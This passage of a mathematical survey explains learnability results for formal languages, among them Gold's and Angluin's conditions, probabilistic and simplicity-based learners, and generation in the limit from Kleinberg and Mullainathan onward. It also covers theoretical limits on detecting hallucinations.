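*Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) proved that the annotations can be even shorter. One bit at the end of each string, which gives it one of two colours, is enough to make every listable class of infinite languages learnable. If the class also contains finite languages, all their strings get a third colour, and a learner that sees it guesses exactly the set of strings it has seen so far.

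An earlier example was the class containing the set of all integers and every set of the integers from some starting point upwards. This class becomes learnable if each number comes with one extra bit, which we can treat as a colour. In each set with a starting point, the smallest number is red and the rest are blue. In the set of all integers, every number is blue. The learner guesses all the integers until it sees a red number, then guesses the set that starts there.

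For a general class, an annotator can go through all the pairs in which one language, L, is a proper subset of another, L′. For each pair, the annotator picks a string in L that is longer than any picked before, and colours it red in L and blue in L′. Any string never picked for a language is blue in that language. If the target is L, the red string eventually appears and rules out L′. A single wrong bit can make the learner reject the target, because if that string arrives blue, it fits L′ and contradicts L.

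To use this scheme, the annotator must know every language the learner is considering, as well as the target. Charikar and colleagues also proved that a single two-colour scheme, fixed for all infinite languages, works for every listable class, so the annotator would not need to know the class. But they showed that no such scheme, with any finite number of colours, can be a *Borel map*. Borel maps include essentially every function with an explicit construction, so nobody could write down a usable rule for the colours. The scheme that counts possible continuations avoids this problem, but it requires annotating every letter and uses more colours for larger alphabets.

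### Pairs with one valid member

Negative information does not always help, even when every example includes some. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of strings, one in the target and one outside it, without being told which is which. Every string in the target must appear in some pair, but not every string outside it has to.

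When these pairs contain no errors, they let a learner identify strictly fewer classes than ordinary text does. Suppose the class consists of two infinite languages with no strings in common, {a₁, a₂, …} and {b₁, b₂, …}. One positive example would identify the language, but the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on fit both languages, so the learner can never tell which is correct. The pairs also may not prevent Gold's trap. If some string z lies outside the union of a growing chain of languages, the adversary can pair every example with z, which gives the learner no more information than the text alone.

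Li and colleagues found exactly which classes are learnable from such pairs. Every language must have a tell-tale, as with text, and if neither of two languages in the class contains the other, they must share at least one string and together include all strings. If up to k of the pairs in the whole presentation may be wrong and the learner knows k, two such languages must share at least 2k + 1 strings. Whenever one language in the class contains another, the larger one's tell-tale must also include at least 2k + 1 strings that the smaller one lacks.

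Pairs can be better than text when the data contain errors. Consider the class of sets that each lack exactly one positive integer. If a text may contain one wrong example, the list 1, 2, 3, … could come from any of these sets, so no learner can identify them. But every correct pair contains the missing number. After the pairs (5, 2), (5, 9) and (5, 14), the learner guesses that 5 is missing, and one wrong pair such as (3, 8) does not change its guess. A single learner can tolerate any finite number of wrong pairs, without knowing how many there are, by counting how many pairs leave out each number. It cannot tolerate errors that continue forever, however rare they become.

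People can provide such pairs when they can see that two items belong in different categories but do not want to reveal which is which. Li and colleagues mention labels that are sensitive or expensive to collect. Each pair needs only one comparison, but using pairs instead of labels limits which rules the learner can identify.

### A checker for a larger set

Sometimes a program can reject many wrong strings without knowing the target. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers a proof checker, which determines whether a piece of formal mathematics is valid. The target is the set of valid statements that mathematicians would find valuable, and the learner sees examples of these. The checker supplies negative examples by rejecting invalid statements, but it cannot reject valid statements that are worthless.

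Li and colleagues ask when a program can eventually produce all the valuable statements it has not seen and no others. They proved that the checker does not make this possible for any additional classes. For candidate targets within the same set of valid statements, Angluin's tell-tale condition still determines whether the task is possible. By contrast, Kalavasis and colleagues had shown that negative examples of the target itself make it possible for every listable class.

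The same reasoning applies to identifying the target. Suppose the checker accepts all positive integers, and the target is either ℕ or one of the sets {1, …, n}. The checker rejects −3 and accepts 102 whichever set is the target, so its answers cannot help the learner choose between them. A learner without the checker could have all these answers built in from the start. If different candidates had different checkers, the answers could help the learner identify the checker, but not distinguish between candidates with the same one.

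Checkers of this kind often need little computation, as when a compiler rejects text that is not a valid program. But if the target is the set of programs that do what a particular person wants, the useful negative examples are valid programs that do something else, and finding those requires someone who can judge what the person wants.

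## What probability and a preference for simple rules add

Gold's theorem allows the examples to come in the worst possible order. Suppose instead that each example is a random draw from the target, with every member equally likely. The target is either the 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 or all the whole numbers from 1 to 100.

The first example is 38. A draw produces 38 with probability 1/50 if the target is the even numbers, and with probability 1/100 if it is all the numbers. This example and each further even number therefore double the odds in favour of the smaller rule. If the learner first thought the two rules equally likely, ten even draws give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, for the even numbers. If it first thought the larger rule 100 times as likely, the odds after ten even draws are still about 10 to 1 for the smaller one.

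In Gold's model, ten even numbers fit both rules, but here the missing odd numbers are also evidence against the larger rule. Linguists call this *indirect negative evidence*, meaning that the continued absence of an expected example suggests it is not allowed. Such evidence never proves the smaller rule, since a single odd number could still rule it out.

A learner that judged rules only by size would go back to guessing exactly the numbers it had seen. Suppose the ten draws are all different. The rule that allows only those ten numbers gives each draw a probability of 1/10, five times the probability under the even-number rule, so it makes the whole sample 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, times as likely.

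But there are about 17 trillion sets of ten numbers up to 100, and a learner cannot give each of them as much prior probability as "the even numbers". Suppose it gives half the probability to "the even numbers" and divides the other half evenly among all the sets. The set containing only the ten numbers drawn then starts out about 17 trillion times less likely than the even numbers, and after the ten draws it is still about 1.8 million times less likely. A preference for simple rules has the same effect, because most sets have no short description.

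### When the examples are not random draws

The doubling depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose the learner picks ten even numbers itself, asks whether each is allowed, and is told "yes" every time. Every answer would be "yes" under either rule, so the odds do not change. If the teacher draws one number and repeats it ten times, the evidence is 2 to 1, the same as for a single draw.

A teacher who allows all the numbers but happens to think only of even ones is more dangerous. After ten examples, a learner that assumes random draws will put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the wrong rule, and further examples will make it more confident. The learner makes the opposite error with a helpful teacher, who would probably include an odd number early on to convey "all the numbers". Ten even numbers from such a teacher are therefore stronger evidence for the even rule than the learner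 calculates.

The calculation also needs a different notion of size when a rule has infinitely many members. Nobody can draw from all the positive integers with equal probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity, not 1. Some members must therefore be more likely than others, and the learner needs some information about their probabilities.

### Weighing simplicity against fit

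In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) considered candidate grammars that assign a probability to each choice of rule. These probabilities determine how likely a grammar is to generate any given string.

Horning explained why guessing the simplest grammar that fits is not enough. In any list of grammars ordered by simplicity, only finitely many come before a given grammar for an infinite language. But the language has infinitely many finite subsets, so the grammars for all but finitely many of them come later in the list. If the language to be learned is one of these later subsets, the grammar for the infinite language also fits every example, so the learner never reaches the right one.

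A grammar's score must therefore also depend on how well it fits the sample. Horning used Bayes' theorem, by which a grammar's probability after the sample is proportional to its *prior* probability (its probability before the sample) multiplied by the probability it gives the sample. If each halving of probability counts as one bit, the learner looks for the grammar with the fewest total bits, adding those for its prior probability to those for the probability it gives the sample.

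Horning illustrated this with ten strings: b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa and aabb. One grammar generates every string of a's and b's, while another generates only those with an even number of a's. Horning took the priors from a random process that produces grammars, in which longer grammars are usually less likely.

| Cost in bits | Every string | Even number of a's |
|---|---|---|
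| The grammar | 15 | 23 |
| Each letter of the sample | 2 | 1.58 |
| All 32 letters | 64 | 50.7 |
| Total | 79 | 73.7 |

The narrower grammar starts out 256 times less likely, but each letter multiplies its odds by 4/3. It takes the lead at the twentieth letter, and by the end it is about 39 times as likely as the other. (Horning gives 44, because he rounded the cost per letter before multiplying.)

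Horning's general result covers any list of probabilistic grammars with known priors, provided the strings are independent draws from one of them. The learner eventually finds a correct grammar as long as the correct one has a nonzero prior, though a badly chosen prior delays this. Horning worked with context-free grammars, which Gold had proved unlearnable from arbitrary text.

Horning called independence "the really strong condition". He thought it almost certainly held for photographs of particle tracks, one of the uses he had in mind, and might be a good approximation for speech recognition.

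### What the learner must know about the probabilities

In 1988 Angluin examined how much of Horning's result depends on knowing the probabilities. She assumed that examples are drawn independently, that every member of the target has positive probability, and that nothing else can appear. If the possible distributions form a list that a program can approximate, a learner can identify the target with probability 1. If any such distribution is allowed, a learner can identify a class with probability 1 only if some learner can identify it from every text, so random sampling makes no further classes learnable.

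For example, suppose the target is either ℕ or one of the sets {1, …, n}, and the learner knows that if it is ℕ, then 1 appears with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The learner can start by guessing ℕ. When the largest number so far is n, it waits for n × 2ⁿ further examples. If none is larger than n, it guesses {1, …, n}, and it returns to ℕ if a larger number ever appears.

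If the target is ℕ, each draw exceeds n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the learner should see about n larger numbers during its wait. The probability that it sees none, and so retreats by mistake, is at most e⁻ⁿ. When n is 10, the wait is 10,240 examples and this probability is below 1 in 22,000. It shrinks so fast as n grows that the learner almost certainly makes only finitely many mistaken retreats. If the target is {1, …, n}, the learner settles on it once n has appeared and the wait is over.

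The length of the wait matters. The learner in the section on Gold's proof that retreats after 1,000 examples without a larger number will almost certainly retreat infinitely often with these same probabilities for ℕ. Once the largest number so far is 20, the chance of a larger one appearing within the next 1,000 draws is only about one in a thousand.

No schedule of waits works for every distribution, because an adversary can choose the probabilities instead of the examples. If every draw is 1, any learner for this class must eventually guess {1}, say after N₁ draws. The adversary gives 2 a probability so small that it is unlikely to appear in those draws. If 1 and 2 are the only possible numbers, there must be some larger number of draws, N₂, after which the learner probably guesses {1, 2}. The adversary then makes 3 unlikely to appear in the first N₂ draws, and continues in this way.

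In the end every positive integer has positive probability, so the target is ℕ. But after N₁ draws, N₂ draws and so on, the learner has at least an even chance of guessing a finite set, so it cannot settle on ℕ with probability 1.

The learner can succeed without knowing the exact probabilities. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) describes a learner that can identify any listable class with probability 1 if a program can compute a lower limit on how often each string appears in each language. The waiting rule above uses such a limit, since it relies on larger numbers being common enough to appear in time.

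Kapur and Bilardi also adapted their method to cases where the probabilities only fall, or only rise, along a known list of strings. If they only fall, and 4 has appeared many times while 3 never has, then 3 is probably not in the target. But this assumption doesn't help rule out strings that come later in the list than everything seen so far.

### Predicting without naming the rule

*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) changed both the standard of success and the source of examples. The learner sees a stream of 0s and 1s, which can encode any series of sentences, and has to estimate the probability that the next symbol is 0. The stream may come from any computer program supplied with coin tosses. The examples need not be independent, so earlier sentences can affect later ones.

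The learner gives every such process a weight that halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. After each symbol, it updates the weights by Bayes' theorem and uses them to average the processes' predictions. A process that allows everything has a short program but predicts each symbol poorly, so it loses weight to one that captures more of the regularities. Chater and Vitányi prove an overgeneralisation theorem, which shows how the learner eliminates models of the language that are too general.

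The main result about this learner is due to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978. Let μ be the true process and let K(μ) be the length in bits of its shortest program. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability for 0 and the true probability, and square it. Then:

*the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole infinite stream, is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ).*

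The bound follows from the weights. The true process has a weight of at least 2 to the power −K(μ), so the learner assigns any stretch of the stream at least that fraction of its true probability. In Horning's terms, encoding the stream with the learner's predictions takes on average at most K(μ) bits more than encoding it with perfect ones, however long the stream. A prediction that is wrong by d adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average, which limits the total of the squared errors.

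For example, if the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. On average, the learner is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 on fewer than 35,000 symbols, even in an endless stream. A program twice as long doubles the limit.

A learner can predict well without finding the right rule. If the target is ℕ but numbers above 50 appear once in a billion draws, a learner that predicts as if the target were {1, …, 50} makes almost no error. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) likewise uses a bound on the total prediction error and does not claim that the learner recovers the grammar. Chater and Vitányi do show that, if the examples contain no errors, such a learner can come to judge grammaticality as accurately as we like, in a probabilistic sense.

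No program can carry out this method in full, as Chater and Vitányi point out. Every program that makes such predictions fails badly on some computable stream. In one such stream, each symbol is the one the program considers less likely, or 1 if it considers both equally likely. Another program can produce this stream, and the predictor's probability for the next symbol is off by at least 1/2 at every step.

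The bound also depends on the programming language used to measure K(μ). Changing the language changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed amount, so the total error stays finite. But that amount can greatly affect how many examples the learner needs. Chater and Vitányi's results do not establish that children hear enough.

### How fast the probability of error falls

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use Angluin's sampling model to study how quickly a learner can identify the target. They measure the probability that the learner's guess is wrong after n independent draws. The next section covers their main subject, which is whether a learner can produce all of the target's unseen strings.

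In the example of the two rules about numbers up to 100, suppose the learner guesses the even numbers until it sees an odd one. If the target is all the numbers, the guess is wrong after n draws only if every draw was even. If all the numbers are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/2ⁿ. If the odd numbers together have a probability of only 1/1,000, the chance is 0.999ⁿ, which is still about 37 per cent after 1,000 draws. Both chances fall exponentially, but the second falls much more slowly. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore let the constants in a rate depend on the distribution.

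They prove that there are only two possibilities for a listable class, apart from trivial cases:

- If every language in the class has a tell-tale, some learner's probability of error falls almost exponentially. For any function g that grows more slowly than n, a learner can achieve the rate e to the power −g(n), and no learner can do better than an exponential rate.
- If some language has no tell-tale, no learner achieves any rate on the class.

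The same classes are learnable from random samples as from arbitrary text, as Angluin's result would lead us to expect. For these classes, Gold's framework guarantees only eventual success, while sampling lets us also say how quickly a learner succeeds. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that a fully exponential rate is possible for finite classes, for classes of finite languages, and for learners that see labelled examples or can query whether one language in the class contains another.

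In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the number of examples must be enough for any distribution, but the learned rule need not be exact. The learner must have a high probability of finding a rule that makes few errors on random items. If odd numbers appear once in 1,000 draws, a learner that wrongly excludes them errs on only one item in 1,000, which may be acceptable. Positive examples alone are still rarely enough. Muggleton reports in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* (2023) that only one of the kinds of rule Valiant considered has been proved PAC-learnable from positive examples. Such a rule is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of up to k properties. With a fixed set of yes-or-no properties, there are only finitely many different items, whereas Gold's theorem concerns classes with an infinite language.

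### Does indirect negative evidence escape Gold's theorem?

Prinz proposed that children predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it. This would give children plenty of negative evidence without anyone correcting them. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem still applies, because it covers learners that use indirect negative evidence as well as those that prefer simple rules. Chater and Vitányi, however, conclude that a preference for simplicity does allow learning from positive examples, "in apparent contrast" to Gold.

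The learner that waits for n × 2ⁿ examples shows how both can be right. It relies on indirect negative evidence, and it fails Gold's standard just as the learner that retreats after 1,000 examples does. Given a text for ℕ that repeats each number until the learner retreats, it never settles on one guess.

If the examples are drawn at random with the probabilities given earlier, this text has probability zero, and so does the whole set of texts on which the learner fails. The learner therefore succeeds by the probabilistic standard, which allows failure on a set of texts whose total probability is zero. Gold's standard requires success on every text, and Johnson is right that no learner can meet it on this class by using missing examples.

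However, which texts are improbable depends on the distribution, and the learner's waiting times were chosen to suit a particular one. Angluin's result shows that the advantage disappears if any distribution is possible. Prinz's proposal is therefore an incomplete answer to Gold. He would also have to explain how the learner knows how often a permitted sentence should appear, since a sentence may be missing only because it is rare. Johnson's reply leaves open whether the texts that defeat a learner ever occur in practice, though he doubts that they do in a normal environment.

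### Learning a program from one example

Muggleton applies the same ideas to a puzzle like those in intelligence tests. If "alice" becomes "ECILA", what does "bert" become? Most people answer "TREB", although infinitely many rules fit the example, including one that always returns "ECILA".

Muggleton assumes that the teacher picks a program at random, with known prior probabilities, and then draws examples at random from the input-output pairs that the program allows. He defines the *size* of a program H as sz(H) = −ln(prior probability of H), so that less probable programs are larger. Its *generality*, g(H), is the probability that a pair drawn at random from all possible pairs satisfies it. After m examples, the most probable program is the one that fits them all and has the smallest value of:

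*sz(H) + m × ln g(H).*

The second term repeats the size calculation. For numbers drawn from 1 to 100, the even numbers have generality 1/2 and all the numbers have generality 1, so each example favours the even numbers by ln 2, a factor of two. As m grows, generality counts for more relative to the prior, which lets the method avoid the problem that Horning found with a fixed order of simplicity.

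Muggleton had earlier derived limits on the expected error for targets with generality of at most 1/2. The limit is (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m for m positive examples alone, and (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m for m examples that include both positive and negative ones. After 100 examples, the limits are about 11.5 and 10.7 per cent, so negative examples improve the guarantee only slightly. For a single positive example, the 2023 paper gives a limit of 4.66 × g(T), where g(T) is the generality of the target T. This limit is below 5 per cent if g(T) is at most 0.01.

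Muggleton's system DeepLog searches for short programs and tries more specific ones before more general ones. It builds them from a library of 62 basic operations, which Muggleton developed while working on 57 problems. Given only the pair alice and ECILA, it first finds a sequence of 17 steps that turns alice into ECILA by moving and capitalising each letter in turn. It then looks for repetition and replaces the sequence with a loop, giving a five-clause program that works for words of any length. This took less than a second on a laptop.

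DeepLog also learned a regular language from the single string abcdefcdefgh. Its program accepts ab, then any number of copies of cdef, then gh. In another test, DeepLog was given one route out of a 16-storey building, starting from a particular place on the top floor. The resulting program leads to the exit from three different places on any floor.

Muggleton gives the program for reversing and capitalising words an expected accuracy above 99.94 per cent. This figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts errors over all possible pairs of words, almost all of which violate the rule. A program that accepts only the pair alice and ECILA would misclassify fewer than one pair in 7,000, well within the error limit, but would give no output for "bert".

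DeepLog generalises from "alice" to "bert" because it prefers short programs, and which program is shortest depends on the library. Reversing and capitalising are easy to express with the operations Muggleton supplied. If the library had included a single operation that always returns "ECILA", the shortest program would have been that operation alone. Further examples with other words would soon rule that program out. With one example, the learner gives the answer people expect only if the rules that are short for it are also the ones people find natural. A later section discusses whether this holds for language models.

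## Producing valid examples without identifying the rule

Muggleton's system had to find a whole program before it could turn "bert" into "TREB". In many tasks, the learner needs to produce only new answers, not the rule behind them. A language model, for example, writes sentences without stating a grammar.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary and his texts but changed the task to fit this kind of use. After each example, the learner outputs a string instead of a guess at the target. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every output is a member of the target that has not yet appeared in the text. Their main theorem, from 2024, is:

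*For every countable class of infinite languages, some algorithm generates in the limit from every text for every language in the class.*

A class is countable if we can put its languages in a list L₁, L₂, L₃, …. The languages must be infinite because the algorithm would eventually run out of new strings in a finite one. The algorithm must be able to check whether any string belongs to any language on the list. But it cannot query whether a string belongs to the target language, and it gets no feedback on its outputs.

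Some classes that no learner can identify are easy to generate from. One such class, from the section on Gold's proof, contains the set of all integers and every set of the integers from some starting point upwards. From the first example onwards, a learner can produce a valid new one by adding 1 to the largest number it has seen. If the class also contains sequences with other step sizes, such as 3, 8, 13, 18, …, the learner needs two different examples. After seeing 8 and 18, it knows that 28, 38 and so on belong to the target, although the step could be 1, 2, 5 or 10.

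These learners output only strings that belong to every language in the class that fits the examples. In a finite class of infinite languages, this method always works after a fixed number of different examples. Suppose the class contains the even numbers and a set made up of the odd numbers, 2 and 4. The two sets share only 2 and 4, so any three different examples are enough to identify the target. If the class instead contains the language of all strings and the language of even-length strings, the learner can output even-length strings without seeing any examples, but no fixed number of examples is always enough to identify the target.

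In an infinite class, the languages that fit may have nothing in common except the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a class in which each language is an arithmetic sequence plus an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. The examples seen so far could all be extras, so no other number is certain to belong to the target. A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest examples and adding the gap between them to the larger one. Because there are only finitely many extras, the two largest examples will eventually both come from the sequence.

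The theorem requires the class to be countable. Suppose instead that the target could be any infinite set of positive integers. Whenever the learner outputs a number that has not been shown, the adversary leaves that number out of the target and shows a different new one. The numbers shown form an infinite target set, and the learner never outputs a member of it that has not already been shown. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives an exact condition for generation that also covers uncountable classes. It also proves that if any learner can generate from a class, so can one that ignores the order and repetition of the examples.

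### How the algorithm works

A learner that generates from the first language on its list that fits the examples could get stuck on one that is too large, and could then keep producing some wrong outputs forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller languages. A language is *consistent* if it contains all the examples so far. A language on the list is *critical* if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that comes before it. After t examples, the algorithm finds the last critical language among the first t on the list and outputs the first string in that language that has not yet appeared.

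Suppose the list consists of three sets, in this order: all positive integers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The target is the even numbers. A run might begin as follows.

| Step | Example | Critical languages among those considered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | All integers | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | All integers, evens | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | All integers, evens, multiples of 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | All integers, evens | 2 |

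The first output is wrong because the algorithm has not yet considered the even numbers. At step 3 it also considers the multiples of 4. They fit the examples 4 and 8 and lie inside both earlier sets, so the algorithm generates from them. The multiples of 4 are not the target, but the output, 12, is still correct because it is even.

The target eventually becomes critical. Only finitely many languages come before it on the list. Those that contain the whole target don't prevent it from being critical. Each of the others lacks some member of the target and becomes inconsistent with the text once that member appears. After all these members have appeared, every consistent language before the target contains it, so the target is critical from then on.

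From then on, any critical language further down the list is a subset of the target, because a critical language by definition lies inside every consistent language before it, and the target is one of these. Once the algorithm has also considered enough languages to reach the target, the last critical language is either the target or a subset of it, so every output is then valid.

The critical languages form a chain, each contained in the one before, and the algorithm never determines which of them is the target. Identifying the target would require stopping at exactly the right place on the chain, but the algorithm can still generate valid examples if it goes past the target, because every later language contains only strings that are also in the target.

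No general method can determine whether one infinite language is contained in another, so a program cannot always find the critical languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program compares languages only on the first m strings, and it increases m until it finds a string to output. As m grows, a language that looked critical may turn out not to be, and the program then returns to an earlier language in the list. At step t this can happen fewer than t times, so the program eventually stays with one infinite language and finds a new string in it. The output is always among the first m strings, on which the program has compared the languages, so the argument about safe languages still applies.

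The algorithm can also continue a *prompt*, a string that its output must start with. The adversary may choose a different prompt at every step, including ones unlike any example so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof requires every language in the class to contain arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. This condition is strong because a prompt that is possible under one candidate rule may be impossible under another.

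### How much of the target the outputs cover

An algorithm that always prefers smaller languages may produce very little of the target. Let Aₙ be the set containing the numbers from 1 to n and all the multiples of 2ⁿ. For example, A₃ is {1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24, …}. Suppose the list is ℕ, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, the target is ℕ, and the text is 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, …. Once the numbers from 1 to n have appeared, the last critical language is Aₙ, and its smallest unseen member is 2ⁿ. From step 2 onwards, the outputs are therefore 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. These are all valid, but the share of the numbers from 1 to m that they cover approaches zero as m grows.

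Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to *mode collapse*, in which a trained model produces only a few kinds of output. They compare the errors the algorithm makes early on, when it generates from too large a language, to *hallucination*, a language model's plausible but false text. They left open whether some other algorithm could produce only valid strings and still cover the whole target.

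Researchers study this question by letting the learner output a set of strings at each step, as a trained model can produce many different texts. The learner generates with *full breadth* if, from some point on, this set contains every unseen member of the target and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* that a learner can do this for a countable class if and only if the class is identifiable in the limit. Full breadth is therefore impossible for the regular languages and most other standard classes.

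Suppose the learner may be any function, and its set eventually contains exactly the members of the target it has not yet seen. Adding the examples seen so far to that set gives the target itself, so the learner could have identified the target.

A program cannot read off an infinite set in this way. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues had first proved the impossibility for generators whose possible outputs a program can check one string at a time. These generators include every system that, like a language model, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with finite computation for each. The result also holds when the examples are drawn at random. But if the learner need not cover the whole target, its probability of error can fall exponentially on every countable class.

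Kalavasis and colleagues also studied learners that may omit finitely many of the target's strings, which makes the task only a little easier. Such a learner exists exactly when each language L in the class has a finite subset such that every language in the class that contains this subset and lies within L lacks only finitely many of L's strings. The class consisting of ℕ and the sets Aₙ does not meet this condition, because any finite set of positive integers lies inside some Aₙ, which lacks infinitely many numbers. If numbers are written as strings of a's, all these sets are regular, so the class of regular languages does not meet the condition either.

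The class made up of ℕ and every set that lacks exactly one positive integer passes the test, although no learner can identify it. The learner can output every number except the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the target lacks only 5, then 5 eventually becomes the smallest unseen number, and from then on the output matches the target. If the target is ℕ, the output always lacks one number, but that number keeps changing.

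A learner on this class has to keep changing the set it outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the set must eventually stop changing, it can cover all but finitely many strings only when the class is identifiable. The weaker requirement therefore doesn't help someone who wants to finish training and then use the resulting model.

In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei introduced an approach that allows the outputs to miss infinitely many strings and measures the share of the target they cover, called *density*. If the target is ℕ and the outputs are the even numbers, the density is one half. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues describe this approach in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) as more tractable than many earlier measures, which turned out to be about as hard to satisfy as identification.

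Density does not distinguish between kinds of string, so a learner could cover half of the target while ignoring some kinds altogether. Charlotte Peale, Vinod Raman and Omer Reingold required the outputs to represent given groups of strings in proportion, and showed that this is possible for every countable class. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) instead allows errors to continue for ever, and measures both the share of outputs that are valid and the share of the target that the outputs cover.

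### Detecting invalid outputs

Suppose a separate program, the detector, has to judge whether a generator ever produces anything invalid. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats the target as the set of true statements. The detector receives a text for the target and can check whether any given string is among the generator's possible outputs. After each example, it reports whether all those outputs belong to the target. It succeeds if, for every target, text and generator, its reports are all correct from some point on.

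Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector of a generator's errors exists for a countable class if and only if the class is identifiable in the limit. Suppose the class contains ℕ and every set {1, …, n}, and the generator can produce every positive integer. Its outputs are all valid only if the target is ℕ. The adversary shows 1 until the detector reports errors, then shows 2 until it reports errors again, and so on. If the detector ever stops reporting errors, the adversary keeps showing the same number n. The target is then {1, …, n}, and the detector is wrong because the generator does make errors. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every positive integer, so the target is ℕ, and the detector reports errors infinitely often although there are none.

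Karbasi and colleagues prove the general result by showing how to turn an identifier into a detector and a detector into an identifier. At step t, a detector built from an identifier takes the identifier's latest guess at the target and checks the first t strings. It reports errors if the generator can produce any of these strings that the guess excludes. Once the guess is right, the search will eventually reach any real error.

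Given a detector, the identifier takes the languages on its list that fit the examples and tests each one as if it were a generator's set of outputs. It guesses the first language that passes. The examples eventually rule out any earlier language that lacks a member of the target, and the detector eventually rules out any that contains the whole target and more. The detector thus lets the identifier reject guesses that are too large, which positive examples alone cannot do.

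This result is consistent with the theorem that generation is always possible, because a generator can limit its outputs to safe strings, while a detector has to assess whatever set it receives.

The difficulty also depends on the generator having infinitely many possible outputs. If the set of outputs were finite, a detector could report an error until every string in the set had appeared in the text. This method would eventually give the right answer in every case, but it is a poor way to check a new statement, because it would reject every true statement until that statement appeared in the text.

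Detection becomes possible for every countable class if the detector receives a labelled presentation. The detector reports an error once it receives a string marked "out" that the generator can produce. Every invalid string eventually appears with its label, so the detector eventually reports an error if and only if the generator can make one.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The support is limited because the proof assumes that someone eventually labels every string, while people can judge only a tiny fraction of what a model might write. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

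### Making several guesses

As the section on Gold's proof reported, a learner that makes k guesses at once, and needs only one of them to be right, can succeed exactly when the class splits into k smaller classes, each learnable with one guess. Charikar and colleagues derived this from a condition on tell-tales. For two guesses, the condition is:

*Every language L in the class has a finite part T such that every smaller language in the class that contains T has an ordinary tell-tale.*

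The learner first uses Angluin's method with these sets T in place of tell-tales to get a guess L, which may be too large. If L is too large, the target is one of the smaller languages that contain T, all of which have ordinary tell-tales. The learner then applies Angluin's method to only these languages to get its second guess. For three guesses, the smaller languages need only meet the condition for two guesses, and so on.

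This condition explains why two guesses are enough for the class containing the full set of integers and every set that lacks one integer. If we add every set that lacks two integers, the sets that lack one lose their tell-tales, and the learner needs three guesses. In general, if the sets may lack up to k integers, the learner needs k + 1 guesses.

To defeat a learner that makes two guesses on the class with up to two missing integers, the adversary switches between possible targets:

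1. Show the integers in a fixed order until one of the guesses is the full set.
2. Choose an integer i that has not appeared, and withhold it until one of the guesses is the set without i. If the other guess is no longer the full set, go back to step 1 and show i.
3. Otherwise, withhold another integer j as well, until one of the guesses is the set without i and j. The learner now has room for only one of its earlier guesses. If it has dropped the full set, go back to step 1. If it has dropped the set without i, go back to step 2 with the same i and show j.

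If the learner never makes the guess the adversary is waiting for at some step, it fails on the set the adversary is then showing. If the adversary returns to step 1 infinitely often, every integer eventually appears, and the learner has left out the full set infinitely often. Otherwise, the adversary eventually keeps returning to step 2 with the same i, and the learner fails on the set without i. Unlike the simplest form of Gold's argument, this one does not fix in advance which target the learner will fail on.

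A list of guesses that includes the correct one can help a learner generate valid examples, even if the learner cannot tell which guess is correct. Any string that belongs to all the guesses belongs to the correct one, so it is safe to output. If the guesses are "all positive integers" and "all positive integers except 5", the learner can output any positive integer except 5, as the earlier learner did. This does not work for every class, because the guesses may have no new strings in common.

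### Generating with limited memory

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm checks each language against every example so far, so it needs more and more memory. Kleinberg and colleagues studied a learner with no memory, which sees only the current example and must output an infinite subset of the target language. They proved that this learner can succeed on every countable class of infinite languages if each string appears only finitely many times in the text.

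When the learner sees a string x, it goes down the list of languages and takes the strings shared by all those that contain x. It stops before the shared set would become finite, and if x is the nth string in the ordering of all strings, it considers at most the first n languages. Suppose the list is the positive integers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The learner outputs the even numbers when it sees 6 and the multiples of 4 when it sees 8. If the target is the even numbers, both outputs are valid.

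The output is always valid if the learner reaches the target, because the shared set then lies inside the target. Suppose the target is tenth on the list. If the learner stops too early on some x beyond the tenth string, then x belongs to a finite set shared by some of the first ten languages. There are only finitely many such sets, so this can happen for only finitely many strings. Each of these strings appears finitely often, so the learner makes finitely many mistakes. Without the limit on repetition, the adversary could cause infinitely many mistakes by repeating one of these strings forever.

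A memoryless learner has to output a set for this to work. If it output a single string y whenever it saw x, the adversary could show y before x, and y would no longer be new.

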